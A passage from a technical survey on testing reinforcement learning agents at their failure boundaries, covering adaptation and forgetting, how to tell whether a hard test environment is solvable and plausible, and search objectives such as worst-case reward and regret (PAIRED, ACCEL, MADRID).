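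The volumes also depend on the search limits. The table uses the same range for all three algorithms, the narrowest that AlphaTest had set for any of them. PPO's CartPole volume falls from 29% to 14% when its own, wider range is used. Adding parameters also reduces the volume, even if the agent tolerates each change equally well. An agent that could handle half the range of every parameter independently would have a volume of 25% with two parameters and 6% with four. PPO's CartPole volume was 5% with three parameters and 1.4% with four.

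Forgetting was most severe for PPO on MountainCar, where it affected 45% of the region the agent adapted to. Biagiola and Tonella suggest that DQN and SAC forget less there because they store earlier experience and keep training on it, while PPO learns only from new experience. This may explain the MountainCar result, but PPO forgot the least on CartPole.

Doubling the extra training, to the full length of the original, moved the boundary outward. Biagiola and Tonella tried this with the algorithm that had done worst on each task:

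| Task and algorithm | Increase in adaptation volume | Decrease in anti-regression volume |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole, SAC | 47% | 3% |
| Pendulum, DQN | 44% | 13% |
| MountainCar, SAC | 23% | 21% |
| Acrobot, DQN | 24% | 4% |

A boundary of this kind always needs a stated training budget. An environment outside the boundary after half the original training time may be inside it after the full time, though the agent will also have forgotten more.

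Using five runs per environment instead of three reduced the reported standard error of the volume by 48% on average and raised the search time by 71%. Part of the reduction in error comes from the formula, which divides the standard deviation between repetitions by the square root of the number of runs. Going from three runs to five therefore lowers the standard error by 23% even if the volumes vary as much as before. For PPO on Pendulum, the reported error fell by only 12%, so the volumes varied more with five runs.

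The searches with two parameters took between 20 minutes and 3.6 hours, and the longest search with four parameters took 27 hours. But an agent learns these tasks in one to four minutes. If the original training took a day, three runs of half a day in each of 18 environments could take 27 days on one machine. Evaluating a frozen agent in the same environments would need only a few episodes in each.

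### Losses that learning can repair

An environment can lie outside the boundary for a frozen agent but inside it for one that keeps learning. *Position* (2026), which argues for continued learning after deployment, illustrates this with a simple example, Rusting Pendulum, in which friction at the hinge gradually increases. A policy trained at low friction has not learned to apply the larger forces that a rusty hinge requires, so its rewards fall. An agent that keeps learning stays close to the best possible performance.

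Biagiola and Tonella's search limits give some indication of the frozen agent's boundary, which they do not map. When raising a parameter makes the environment harder, they set the limit at four times the value at which the frozen agent first failed. The shared CartPole map ends at a pole length of 4.0, so at least one of the three frozen agents failed at a length of 1.0, twice the default. After more training, DQN could handle lengths up to 2.32 without friction. All three algorithms adapted at the highest friction on the map, so the map's upper friction edge is a search limit, not a boundary.

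On the other tasks, learning seems to have helped less. If a parameter has a default of 1 and the frozen agent fails at 2, the limit is 8, and the interval from 1 to 2 is a seventh of the range. With two such parameters, the environments in which neither exceeds 2 make up 2% of the map. This is the smallest share possible under AlphaTest's rules, so an agent that could adapt to all of these environments would have a volume of at least 2%. Every algorithm on MountainCar and Acrobot had a smaller volume, as did DQN on Pendulum. The agents may still have adapted to larger changes in one parameter, but they could not learn some combinations of fairly modest changes in the time allowed.

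*Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies* (Alfarra, Mazzaglia et al., 2026) directly compares frozen and learning agents on simulated walking robots. Its method, TEMPO, needs no rewards after deployment, unlike AlphaTest's extra training. It relies on the *critic*, a network that learned during the original training to predict future reward. TEMPO leaves the critic unchanged and adjusts the policy towards actions for which the critic predicts high reward. It focuses on situations with low predicted reward and discourages actions for which the critic's prediction is overconfident.

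A four-legged robot, the Go2, scored 25.6 on flat ground without a load. With weights on its body, it scored as follows:

| Added mass | Frozen policy | With TEMPO | 80% of the original score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 kg | 17.5 | 21.5 | 20.5 |
| 7.5 kg | 12.7 | 17.6 | 20.5 |

The frozen robot fails AlphaTest's 20% condition with 5 kg, but the learning robot passes. Both fail with 7.5 kg, although TEMPO recovers more than a third of the loss. Learning therefore moved the boundary past 5 kg, but its exact position is unknown because Alfarra and colleagues chose these masses in advance. TEMPO also raised the average score of a physical Go2 with weights on its legs from 89.8 to 98.7 out of 150.

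The simulated robots showed no forgetting when they returned to flat ground without a load. This contrasts with AlphaTest's results for PPO on MountainCar, though the tasks and training methods differ too much to say why. Forgetting is also less of a problem if the system can keep several policies. *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (2026) stores an archive of policies instead of relying on a single changing one, and tests this approach on simulated robots that go through five levels of friction twice. A system that kept a copy of its original policy could avoid what AlphaTest calls a regression, if it recognised when conditions had returned to normal.

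AlphaTest stops at the first pass, so its verdict leaves out what happens during and after the recovery. *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) uses two measures for a robot coping with a jammed leg or a slippery floor. The highest success rate during learning shows how far the robot recovers, and the average success rate shows how well it performs throughout. AlphaTest's verdict is closer to the first measure, so a robot that kept falling over for an hour before recovering could still count as adapted.

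How gradually the environment changes may also matter. AlphaTest moves the agent from E0 to each new environment in one jump, but some changes, such as a hinge rusting, happen slowly. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) finds that neural networks can preserve their plasticity under gradual change, and that adding intermediate steps to an abrupt change reduces the loss of plasticity. An agent might therefore adapt to environments beyond AlphaTest's boundary if it trained in milder versions first. A tester could check this by taking the agent that adapted to the near side of a boundary pair and training it on the far side.

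An agent may fail to adapt because the environment is too hard or because the agent lost plasticity during its original training. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, measured plasticity by training a network on a small artificial task for a fixed number of steps and calculating the fraction of its error that this removed. They trained SAC agents on three simulated walking and running tasks with noise in the observations or actions. The agents lost the most plasticity early in training. Noise could speed up this loss on harder tasks and slow it down on easier ones. Periodically resetting the networks improved the final results on the two harder tasks.

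Training a new agent from scratch in the same environment would help separate these explanations. If the new agent succeeded with the same amount of training, the environment would be learnable and the old agent's earlier training would be the likely obstacle. Biagiola and Tonella report no such control, so their maps don't show whether an environment is impossible to learn or whether only this agent failed to learn it.

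## When is a hard environment still a valid test?

An agent's failure shows a weakness in the agent only if the test was fair. When a walking robot falls over in a changed simulation, its policy may be at fault, but the simulator may have miscalculated a collision, or the tester may have set a task that no robot could do. The last two explanations become more likely as environments get harder, because a search for hard environments also finds broken and impossible ones.

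A fair test meets four requirements. The simulator behaves correctly, the task is still the intended one, some sequence of actions completes it, and the situation could reasonably occur where the agent will be used. An environment can meet any three of these and fail the other. Suppose a robot 60 cm wide delivers parcels in an office building:

| Requirement that fails | Environment | Why the others hold |
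|---|---|---|
| Correct simulator | One tile of a flat floor has a faulty collision shape, so the wheels catch on nothing | The delivery is the same, the robot can drive around the tile, and flat floors are common |
| Unchanged task | The recipient has moved, but the reward still goes to parcels left in the old room | The simulation is correct, a robot can earn the reward, and people do change rooms |
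| Solvable | The only doorway is 59 cm wide | The physics is correct, the delivery is the same, and narrow doorways exist |
| Plausible | The office has the gravity of the Moon | The simulator handles weak gravity correctly, the delivery is the same, and a slow robot can still make it |

Each failure needs a different repair. When checks fail in generated simulations, *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI for the physical world, similarly traces unstable geometry to the scene, an infeasible goal to the task, and a wrong success signal to the program that scores the result.

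The purpose of a test determines how plausible its environment must be. A tester looking for training faults can use a heavier pole than any real cart would carry, since a mutant that fails where healthy agents succeed is still faulty. But an engineer deciding whether to release an agent can't treat failure with that pole as evidence of danger.

### Simulator errors

A simulation that runs without crashing can still be wrong. *EnvScaler* (2026), a method for generating software environments in which language-model agents use tools, ran 100 rounds of tests on each of 266 new environments and kept the 191 with a success rate above 85%. Most failures came from type or attribute errors in the code. The next most common cause was inconsistent handling of the environment's state.

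A boundary search starts from a simulator that already works, so it should run into fewer programming errors. The greater danger is that extreme parameter values can make the simulator's approximations inaccurate. CartPole, for example, advances in steps of 0.02 seconds and treats accelerations as constant within each step. This matters little for the standard pole, but a very short pole rotates much farther in one step. A tester can check for this problem by repeating the episodes with steps half as long, while the agent still chooses its actions at the original times. If the average reward changes a lot, the simulator's approximation is the likely cause.

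Testers can also look for errors deliberately. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes Gym-Anything for Robotics, a system in which AI coding agents build simulations and separate agents audit them over three rounds. One auditor tries to break the simulation using only actions the robot is allowed to take. GRS, another system in the survey, has a model write both the simulated task and its tests. This is less work, but a single misunderstanding could affect both.

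### DeepJanus and the validity domain

*Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) proposed judging a system by where its failure boundary lies. Its tool, DeepJanus, searches for pairs of similar inputs, one the system handles correctly and one it doesn't. The tester then asks whether the failing input belongs to the *validity domain*, the set of inputs the system ought to handle.

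DeepJanus has been tested on a classifier of handwritten digits and on a simulated self-driving car. It represents a digit as a set of smooth curves and a road as a single curve, all shaped by control points. Moving one of these points changes a pen stroke or a bend, so the result still resembles handwriting or a road, which changing individual pixels would not ensure.

The search starts with inputs that the system handles correctly. It makes two copies of each input and alters one to form a pair. A function called *eval* then scores each input, with a positive score for correct behaviour and a negative score for a failure. For digits, the score is the classifier's confidence in the right answer minus its highest confidence in any other. For the car, it is half the lane's width minus the car's greatest distance from the centre of the lane.

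An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly alters the pairs and keeps the best ones. For a pair *x* with members m₁ and m₂, it tries to maximise f₁ and minimise f₂:

$$f_1(x) = \text{spars}(x, A) - k\,\text{dist}(m_1, m_2)$$

$$f_2(x) = \begin{cases} \text{eval}(m_1)\cdot\text{eval}(m_2) & \text{if positive} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *A* is an archive of the boundary pairs found so far, *spars* is the distance from the new pair to the nearest one in the archive, and *k* is a constant. Minimising f₂ drives the pair to opposite sides of the boundary. Maximising f₁ brings its two members closer together and keeps the pair away from parts of the boundary that the search has already covered. If a new pair is too similar to one in the archive, DeepJanus keeps the pair whose members are closer together.

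If a system handles every valid input correctly, and a tester gradually changes an ordinary input, the system can fail only after the input has stopped being valid. A failure boundary outside the validity domain is therefore a good result. If the boundary runs through the domain, the system fails on some inputs that it should have handled.

Riccio and Tonella checked this by comparing a good and a poor version of each system. The good digit classifier was 99.1% accurate and the poor one 84.3%. They took 90 misclassified digits from each boundary and divided them among 20 human assessors, with one judging each image. A digit counted as valid if the assessor read it as the digit it had been before DeepJanus altered it.

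For roads, a design standard replaced human judges. US highway guidelines recommend that a bend have a radius of at least 47 feet at 15 miles per hour, the speed of the simulated car. A road with a tighter bend counted as invalid. The good driver had trained on 30 varied types of road and the poor driver on a single winding one.

| System | Valid failures | Invalid failures | Share valid |
|---|---|---|---|
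| Good digit classifier | 69 | 21 | 77% |
| Poor digit classifier | 82 | 8 | 91% |
| Good driver | 1 | 141 | 1% |
| Poor driver | 56 | 173 | 24% |

Both differences are statistically significant and in the expected direction, but the road result is much clearer. The good driver's only valid failure was on a road that met the guideline by less than half a foot. People could still read most of the digits that the good classifier got wrong, so by DeepJanus's own standard the classifier has many real faults. The assessors did find these digits harder. On a scale from −2 to 2, their average confidence in the digits they read correctly was 0.46 for the good classifier's boundary and 1.52 for the poor one's.

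The highway guideline is evidence about which roads are plausible, but a car may still be able to drive a road that violates it. The poor driver's training road followed the curve y = 10 sin(x/10), in metres, so its tightest bends had a radius of 10 metres, or about 33 feet. The simulator's autopilot drove this road at up to 15 miles per hour to produce the training data. On the invalid roads at the good driver's boundary, the tightest bend had an average radius of 37 feet, so many of these roads were probably drivable, perhaps at a lower speed.

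Riccio and Tonella also argue that pairing keeps the failing inputs close to the validity domain, because each has a near neighbour that the system handles. This argument holds only if the neighbour is valid. A good system can also handle some invalid inputs, and the good driver's successful roads may well have broken the guideline, since nearly all their failing partners did.

The same reasoning applies to boundary environments in reinforcement learning. Healthy agents score about as well on the near side of the boundary as in E0, so if they solve the task in E0, the new environment is solvable too. However, better training moves the boundary farther out, possibly beyond anything that could occur in use. If a tester finds no shift anywhere in the plausible range, that is a good sign about the agents, even though the search has produced no hard test.

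### Human judges and learned validators

The available checks each cover only some of the four requirements:

| Check | Simulator | Task | Solvability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits on parameters | no | no | only if someone has shown it for the whole range | only if the limits come from real conditions |
| Design standards | no | no | no | for the features they cover |
| Human judges | visible errors | yes | for ordinary tasks | if they know the conditions of use |
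| Learned validators | no | no | no | only resemblance to training data |
| Solving the hardest case | no | no | if it really is the hardest | no |
| Several policies, or one validation policy | no | no | if a policy passes | no |

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, compared human judges with learned validators. They call an image valid if a human expert can confidently give it a label from the classifier's domain, so a picture of a car is invalid for an animal classifier. A valid image doesn't have to be realistic, since a digitally altered dog may look very unreal and still be recognisable as an animal.

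They collected images from five test generators, including DeepJanus, and had two of 220 assessors judge each image. The learned validators were *variational autoencoders*, neural networks that compress an image into a short code and rebuild it. A network trained on the classifier's own training images rebuilds similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. One validator, SelfOracle, rejects an image if its rebuilding error is larger than that of almost all training images. The other, DAIV, sets its threshold using a second collection of images from outside the domain.

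The validators accepted 84% of the generated images and agreed with the human verdict 78% of the time, but they made large errors in both directions. One generator, DeepXplore, altered the brightness of handwritten digits or covered parts of them. DAIV rejected 65 of the 75 DeepXplore digits that people considered valid and accepted all 18 that they considered invalid. Both validators accepted every large photograph, so their 87% agreement with people on these images is just the share that people considered valid.

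Such a validator measures resemblance to the training data, which is a problem because boundary tests are supposed to differ from the training environment. It could also be too lenient. In CartPole, a validator that examined one state at a time would probably accept any pole mass, because a heavier pole moves through the same range of positions and speeds as the original.

These validators also can't detect a changed task. The generator Sinvad altered house-number images that originally showed a 5. People considered 90% of the results valid, but only 9% of the valid ones still showed a 5. A classifier that read the new digit correctly would fail the test, which still expected a 5. Across all five generators, only 38% of the valid house-number images kept their original label. The equivalent mistake in LunarLander would be to move the landing pad but still calculate the reward from the distance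 to its old position.

Human judgements also vary from study to study. In the 2022 comparison, 93% of DeepJanus's valid handwritten digits kept their label. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (2024), which introduced a rival generator, Mimicry, reports 69% for DeepJanus. The studies tested different classifiers and asked people different questions. Riccio and Tonella discarded images when the two assessors disagreed, which probably removed some of the most ambiguous digits. The later study let people choose several digits for one image.

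Judging also becomes harder as images become more complex. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* found that people recognised some class from the domain in 97% of judgements of Mimicry's handwritten digits, but in only 71% of judgements of its photographs. They recognised the original class in 46% of judgements for the digits and 19% for the photographs. Each figure comes from only ten images, so the exact values are uncertain.

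People can judge solvability fairly well when tasks are ordinary. *GroundAct* (2025), a benchmark for language-model agents acting in simulated surroundings, began with 1,518 scenarios that people had approved. Agents with complete knowledge of each environment then tried to solve them. *GroundAct* dropped the 18 scenarios (1.2%) for which the agents found no working solution. A search for hard environments would probably produce more tasks that look solvable but are not.

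If a correct procedure for the task already exists, a program can test an environment by running the procedure in it. *LogicEnvGen* (2026), which generates environments for simulated robots, accepts an environment if the procedure succeeds. In a blind comparison on 110 environments, this check accepted all 89 that human judges considered valid and rejected 20 of the other 21. The judges were checking for the required objects and the stated constraints, so their agreement with the check is not evidence that the environments were plausible.

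### Limits and the hardest case

The cheapest precaution is to give each parameter fixed limits. Separate limits can't rule out impossible combinations, however. In CartPole, each push has a force *F* of 10 and gravity *g* is 9.8. Let *M* be the combined mass of the cart and pole. If the pole starts at rest, leaning at a small angle θ (in radians), even the strongest push can bring it back only if

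$$\theta < \frac{F}{gM}$$

The standard starting angles go up to 0.05. With a pole of mass 20 and the standard cart, the largest recoverable angle is 0.049, so nearly all starts are recoverable. If the cart also has a mass of 20, the largest recoverable angle falls to 0.026, and the pole will fall from about half of the starting positions whatever the agent does. So the same environment can be solvable from some starting positions and unsolvable from others. Tambon and colleagues allowed both masses to reach 20, although their search may not have reached those values.

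In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) set fixed limits on starting conditions and verified that the hardest cases within them were solvable. In CartPole, the cart can start up to 0.9 units from the centre and the pole can lean up to 3 degrees. The hardest cases are the "corners", where position, angle and both speeds are at their limits. Lin and colleagues conclude that any failure within the limits is the agent's fault. They also published strong agents for the three tasks whose starting ranges they had changed, so that others can check that every failure was avoidable.

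Solving the corners covers the rest of the range only if no case between them is harder. There is a good argument that this holds for CartPole, because the motion is almost linear near the upright position. If one series of pushes keeps the pole up from start A and another keeps it up from start B, the average of the two series keeps it up from the point halfway between. Solving all 16 corners would therefore cover every start between them. The argument is approximate because the agent can push only at full force, but rapidly alternating pushes come close to any average.

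The argument doesn't extend to changes in physics. These changes can offset one another, so the hardest case isn't necessarily the one where every parameter is at its limit.

Experts can also disagree about which cases are solvable. In MountainCar, Lin and colleagues identify the hardest start as the middle of the valley at zero speed, and they verified that it is solvable. Kang and colleagues call such starts invalid and fix the car's starting speed to avoid them. Yet both groups define the task as climbing out from the bottom of the valley, so excluding these starts removes cases very close to the ordinary task.

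### Asking other policies

When the hardest case is unknown, a tester can run other agents in the same test. Betten and colleagues' method for choosing difficult tests, Multi-Policy Test Case Selection (MPTCS), keeps a test only if at least one of its policies passes. Because each test has fixed randomness, a single pass proves that some sequence of actions works. But the policy may have been lucky if success depended on a random event it couldn't foresee.

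In four simple video games, between about 40% and 90% of candidate tests had a confirmed solution. Because they used strong policies, Betten and colleagues suspect that many of the other tests are unsolvable. Passing only required surviving the first ten steps, which is much easier than playing the game well. But a test may still be solvable even if every policy in a set fails it.

For each task, Kang and colleagues use one *validation policy*, a strong agent trained independently of the agent under test. They count the tested agent's failure only if the validation policy succeeds in the same test. In random tests, their validation policies failed 0% of the time in MountainCar and BipedalWalker (a two-legged robot on rough ground) and 2.5% of the time in the driving simulator CARLA.

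These rates are low, but the relevant figure is how often a validation policy fails the tests that the agent under test has already failed. The CARLA agent failed 7.2% of random tests. If the two policies' failures were unrelated, the validation policy would fail 2.5% of the tests the agent failed. If it failed only where the agent also failed, it would fail 2.5/7.2, or about 35%, of them. The figure could be higher still in tests from a search that looks for failures.

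Suppose an agent fails 100 tests, 60 of which are solvable, and the validation policy solves 45 of those 60. The tester keeps these 45 failures, all of them real faults, and discards the other 55, which are 40 unsolvable tests and 15 real faults. The check excludes every unsolvable test, but it also misses a quarter of the real faults.

Now suppose the tester adds a second policy that also solves 45 of the 60, and keeps a failure if either policy solves the test. The benefit depends on how much the two policies overlap:

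| Second policy | Tests that both solve | Faults recovered | Faults still discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the same tests | 45 | 0 | 15 |
| Solves mostly the same tests | 42 | 3 | 12 |
| Succeeds independently of the first | 34 | 11 | 4 |
| Overlaps as little as possible | 30 | 15 | 0 |

In practice, the tester wouldn't know that 60 tests were solvable. Two policies make an estimate possible, by a method that ecologists use to count animals. They catch two samples and check how many animals appear in both. If the policies solve n₁ and n₂ tests, and *m* of these are the same, the estimated number of solvable tests is

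$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

For independent policies, this gives 45 × 45/34, or about 60, which is correct. For policies that solve mostly the same tests, it gives 45 × 45/42, or about 48. The tester has already kept 48 failures, so they would wrongly conclude that almost none were missing. Policies with the same weaknesses make the check look more complete than it is. A second policy from a different training algorithm is therefore probably more useful than another seed of the first.

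Discarding real faults can also bias comparisons between search methods. A method that finds very difficult but solvable tests will lose more of its results than one that finds easier tests. To reduce this bias, the tester could sample the discarded tests and either train a new policy for each one or work out from the physics whether any policy could succeed.

### Solvable but implausible

A validation policy can show only that a test is solvable, though Kang and colleagues say their validity checks guarantee "practical plausibility". A strong driving policy might steer safely between ten cars standing sideways on a motorway, but its success would not make that arrangement any more likely to occur.

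A plausible situation can also be unsolvable. A car travelling at 50 km/h and braking at 8 m/s² needs about 12 metres to stop. If a child runs into a narrow street 5 metres ahead, the car can't stop in time, whatever its policy. A tester who requires solvability would discard this test, although it might reveal that the agent was driving too fast for the street. If the test began ten seconds earlier, a more cautious policy could slow down and avoid the collision, so whether a test is solvable can depend on when it starts.

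Vehicle regulation treats the two questions separately. UN Regulation 157 forbids automated lane-keeping systems from causing collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", according to the text in the legal database Lexploria. Foreseeable corresponds roughly to plausible, and preventable to solvable. The European Commission's *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* explains that the regulation provides two models to distinguish preventable from unpreventable scenarios in three types of motorway event. These models play a similar role to a validation policy. They also define how well the system is expected to drive, whereas Kang and colleagues chose the strongest policies they could find.

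Evidence of plausibility has to come from outside the simulation, such as from a design standard, measurements of the conditions the agent will work in, or the judgement of people who know those conditions. For the delivery robot, a tester could measure the building's doorways and ramps and set the search limits accordingly. Even then, some combinations within the limits might not exist, because a building can have narrow doorways and steep ramps without having both in the same place.

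## How can difficulty be weighed against plausibility?

Once a tester knows which conditions are normal, a search can look for environments that are both hard and close to normal. The two aims usually conflict, because agents tend to fail more often as conditions get stranger. A search therefore needs an *objective*, a formula for ranking candidate environments, and different objectives can lead to completely different choices. Suppose a tester has four candidates, with these invented figures:

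| Environment | Success of the agent under test | Success of a strong reference agent | Distance from normal conditions, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.97 | 2 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.90 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 3 |

No agent could complete the task in D. Six objectives lead to the following choices:

| Objective | Choice | What the tester must supply | Built for |
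|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest reward within a distance | D, or B if the limit is below 3 | a distance scale | training |
| Highest regret | C | a reference agent | training |
| Intermediate success | B | repeated episodes | training |
| Widest range with acceptable performance | a range around E0 | performance thresholds | training |
| Likeliest failure | D, or C without unsolvable cases | a probability model | testing |
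| Set of best trade-offs | A, B and C | a reference agent and a distance scale | general use |

### Lowest reward within a distance

The most direct way to find a hard environment is to look for the lowest reward, but without a limit this leads to impossible tasks. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) trained Hopper, a one-legged robot, against an adversary that applied extra forces to its joints and received the negative of the robot's reward. When they removed the limit on the adversary's strength after 300 rounds of training, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there.

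With a limit ε, the objective is

$$\min_{E} R(E) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{dist}(E, E_0) \leq \epsilon$$

where R(E) is the agent's average reward in E. If normal conditions are those of E0, a limit of 2 in the example leads to B and a limit of 3 leads to D. The limit keeps out impossible environments only if they all lie beyond it.

The result also depends on how the tester measures distance. Abdullah, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning*, compare the physics of two simulators instead of their settings. They use the *Wasserstein distance*, which treats a probability distribution as a pile of earth and measures the least work needed to reshape one pile into another. For a given state and action, W₂² is the smallest possible total of probability moved times the square of the distance it moves. The constraint is

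$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\left[W_2^2\big(P_\phi(\cdot \mid s,a),\; P_0(\cdot \mid s,a)\big)\right] \leq \epsilon$$

where φ stands for the simulator's parameters, and P_φ and P₀ are the distributions of the next state in the changed and original simulators. If the simulators have no randomness, W₂ is simply the distance between the two next states. A limit of 0.01 then allows every next state to shift by 0.1, or 1% of them to shift by 1. Abdullah and colleagues consider this a reasonable model of how simulators go wrong, since a useful simulator may have a small constant bias or a rare large error, but not frequent large errors.

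They built the method to train policies, so it alternates between finding the worst φ and improving the policy against it. A tester would freeze the policy and run only the search for φ. In their early experiments, a neural network represented the changed physics of CartPole, which left the search too free. It found worlds in which the pole's angle changed without any change in its angular velocity. They switched to altering the parameters of an existing simulator, so every candidate obeys the simulator's equations. *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Wasserstein Constraint* (2020) also limits the search to a Wasserstein ball around reference physics. But it converts changes in the physics into changes in the current state, so its algorithm needs no list of parameters.

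For small changes, Abdullah and colleagues approximate the constraint as

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\phi-\phi_0)^{\mathsf T} H\, (\phi-\phi_0) \leq \epsilon$$

where φ₀ holds the original parameters and the matrix H measures how strongly each combination of changes affects the next state. This scale takes account of changes that cancel out, such as doubling both of CartPole's masses and the force of each push, which gives a Wasserstein distance of zero. But the average covers only states that an agent reaches by acting at random. Such an agent usually drops CartPole's pole within a second, so a change that mattered only near the ends of the track would hardly count.

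Similar physics is also different from plausible physics. A wet floor changes a robot's motion a lot and is common. To measure plausibility, a tester can put a different matrix into almost the same formula:

$$z^2 = (\phi-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\, \Sigma^{-1} (\phi-\mu)$$

Here μ is the average of the parameters in real use, Σ is their covariance matrix, and *z* (the *Mahalanobis distance*) is a distance in standard deviations that allows for correlations. Suppose a building's doorways are 2 standard deviations narrower than average and its ramps are 2 standard deviations steeper. If the two features are uncorrelated, *z* is 2.8. If narrowness and steepness have a correlation of 0.9, *z* falls to 2.1, but the same doorways with ramps 2 standard deviations gentler than average would have a *z* of 8.9.

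How unusual a given *z* is depends on the number of parameters. With one normally distributed parameter, a *z* of 4 or more occurs about once in 16,000 environments. With 16 independent ones, a *z* of 4 is typical because many small deviations add up, and a limit of 3 would exclude about nine in ten ordinary environments.

### Removing the unsolvable environments

Selecting environments for the lowest reward works much better if every candidate is solvable. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested this in JaxNav, where a simulated robot uses a laser range finder to navigate a map 11 metres square. They trained the robot on the maps where it failed most often. This matched the best method in the comparison when all the candidates were solvable, but did poorly when some were not, because it favoured the unsolvable maps.

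In JaxNav a program can check for a path to the goal, but most tasks have no such check. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving agent whose adversary may choose an extreme snowstorm and a high starting speed. Every policy crashes in those conditions, so all policies have the same worst-case result and training cannot improve it. The paper's method, Feasibility-Guided Exploration, learns which settings are solvable while it trains the policy.

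Because a crash doesn't prove that a setting is impossible, So and colleagues train a classifier on a mixture of settings that some policy has already solved and settings that the current policy is trying. For a setting θ, the classifier should output

$$q(\theta) = \frac{\alpha\, D(\theta) + (1-\alpha)\, p(\theta)\, \rho(\theta)}{\alpha\, D(\theta) + (1-\alpha)\, \rho(\theta)}$$

where D is the density of the solved settings, ρ is the density of the settings the current policy tries, *p* is its chance of staying safe, and α is the weight on the solved settings. Take α = 0.9 and equal densities. If an earlier policy solved a setting and the current one always fails there, *q* is 0.9, so the classifier remembers that the setting is solvable. For an impossible setting, *q* is 0.

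On simulated robots, the resulting policies covered over 50% more of the challenging starting conditions than policies from the best existing method. However, *q* is also 0 for a solvable setting that no policy has solved. The method keeps exploring such settings during training, but a classifier used to filter test settings would exclude them. In the example, the classifier would remove D. It would keep C, which would then have the lowest reward, only if some policy had already succeeded there.

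### Highest regret

A reference agent can deal with impossible environments in a different way. *Regret* is the amount by which it outperforms the agent under test:

$$\text{Regret}(E) = R_{\text{ref}}(E) - R_{\text{agent}}(E)$$

The values for A to D are 0.01, 0.37, 0.80 and 0. D scores nothing because both agents fail, and C scores highest.

Dennis and colleagues introduced this objective in a training method called PAIRED, which has three learning programs. An adversary builds an environment, such as a maze, by placing the start, the goal and the obstacles. Two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist, then try to solve it. The adversary and the antagonist learn to maximise the regret, and the protagonist learns to minimise it. If agents earn more reward for solving a maze faster, the adversary gains most from the easiest maze that the protagonist fails, because the antagonist finishes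 it quickly. The mazes therefore get harder gradually as the protagonist improves.

Dennis and colleagues relate the choice of objective to an older question in decision theory, how to act when the probabilities are unknown. Random environments correspond to Laplace's principle of treating all possibilities as equally likely. Lowest reward corresponds to Wald's maximin rule, which prepares for the worst outcome, and regret to Savage's rule of minimising the largest regret. They trained agents with each objective and tested them on two difficult mazes designed by people, with 50 attempts per maze:

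| Training environments | Success in Labyrinth | Success in Maze |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0% | 0% |
| Lowest reward | 10% | 0% |
| Highest regret | 40% | 18% |

Agents trained on high-regret mazes clearly learned more. This is only indirect evidence that such mazes make good tests, because an agent can learn a lot from an environment that isn't plausible and doesn't reveal a fault.

Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, applied regret directly to testing. The method, MADRID, searches for weaknesses in TiZero, an agent trained to play simulated football. It divides the pitch into 160 cells by the position of the ball and stores a high-regret starting position for each pair of cell and reference policy. It then repeatedly alters a stored position and keeps the new version if its regret is higher. The weaknesses it found include being caught offside. The reference policy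 need not be the better player overall, because if it does well from a position where TiZero does badly, TiZero could have done better there.

The choice of reference agent matters more when the physics changes. PAIRED approximates regret with an antagonist that learns the same environments and, in theory, plays each one perfectly. Suppose a test environment reverses CartPole's controls, so that a push to the left moves the cart right. An agent trained on the reversed version can score 500, while the agent under test drops the pole at once, so the regret is close to its maximum. Yet no agent that responds only to its current observation could balance the pole in both versions, because the observation doesn't show which version it is in, so the regret comes from missing information rather than a fault in the agent. A fairer reference would be a single policy that handles all the candidate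 environments using the same observations as the agent under test.

A weak reference agent also distorts the ranking. If it succeeded in C only 40% of the time, the regret there would fall to 0.30 and B would rank highest. This error is likely in hard environments, where two agents may well share a weakness. Luck can inflate regret too. To give the adversary a clearer signal, PAIRED subtracts the protagonist's average from the antagonist's best result over several attempts. If two identical agents each succeeded 60% of the time over five attempts, the antagonist would almost certainly succeed at least once, and the calculated regret would be about 0.39. A tester should compare both agents' averages over the same episodes.

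### Estimating regret from one agent

Training a good reference agent takes a lot of computation, so later methods try to estimate regret from the agent's own experience. ACCEL, the method in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), stores environments with high estimated regret, makes small changes to them and scores the results. As *TRACED* (2025) explains, the best possible policy is unknown in complex environments, so these methods rely on substitutes for regret. One of them is *maximum Monte Carlo*:

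$$\text{MaxMC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\big(R_{\max} - V(o_t)\big)$$

where R_max is the highest reward the agent has ever obtained in that environment, V(o_t) is the agent's own prediction of its future reward at step *t*, and *T* is the length of the episode.

Suppose success is worth 1, the agent has succeeded at least once in A, B and C, and its prediction stays constant during an episode. If the predictions are perfect, A to D score 0.02, 0.40, 0.90 and 0, close to the true regret. If the agent instead can't tell the environments apart and always predicts 0.42, its average success over the four, then A, B and C all score 0.58, so A, the easiest environment, looks as useful as C, the hardest solvable one.

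Rutherford and colleagues found a similar problem in JaxNav. They selected 2,500 maps spread evenly over all success rates and compared each map's MaxMC score with the robot's success. The score increased slightly with success, although regret should do the opposite. They suspect that the robot predicts its rewards badly because it sees only part of the map. They also examined the maps that each method had stored for training, including those of Prioritised Level Replay, which stores high-scoring random maps without altering them:

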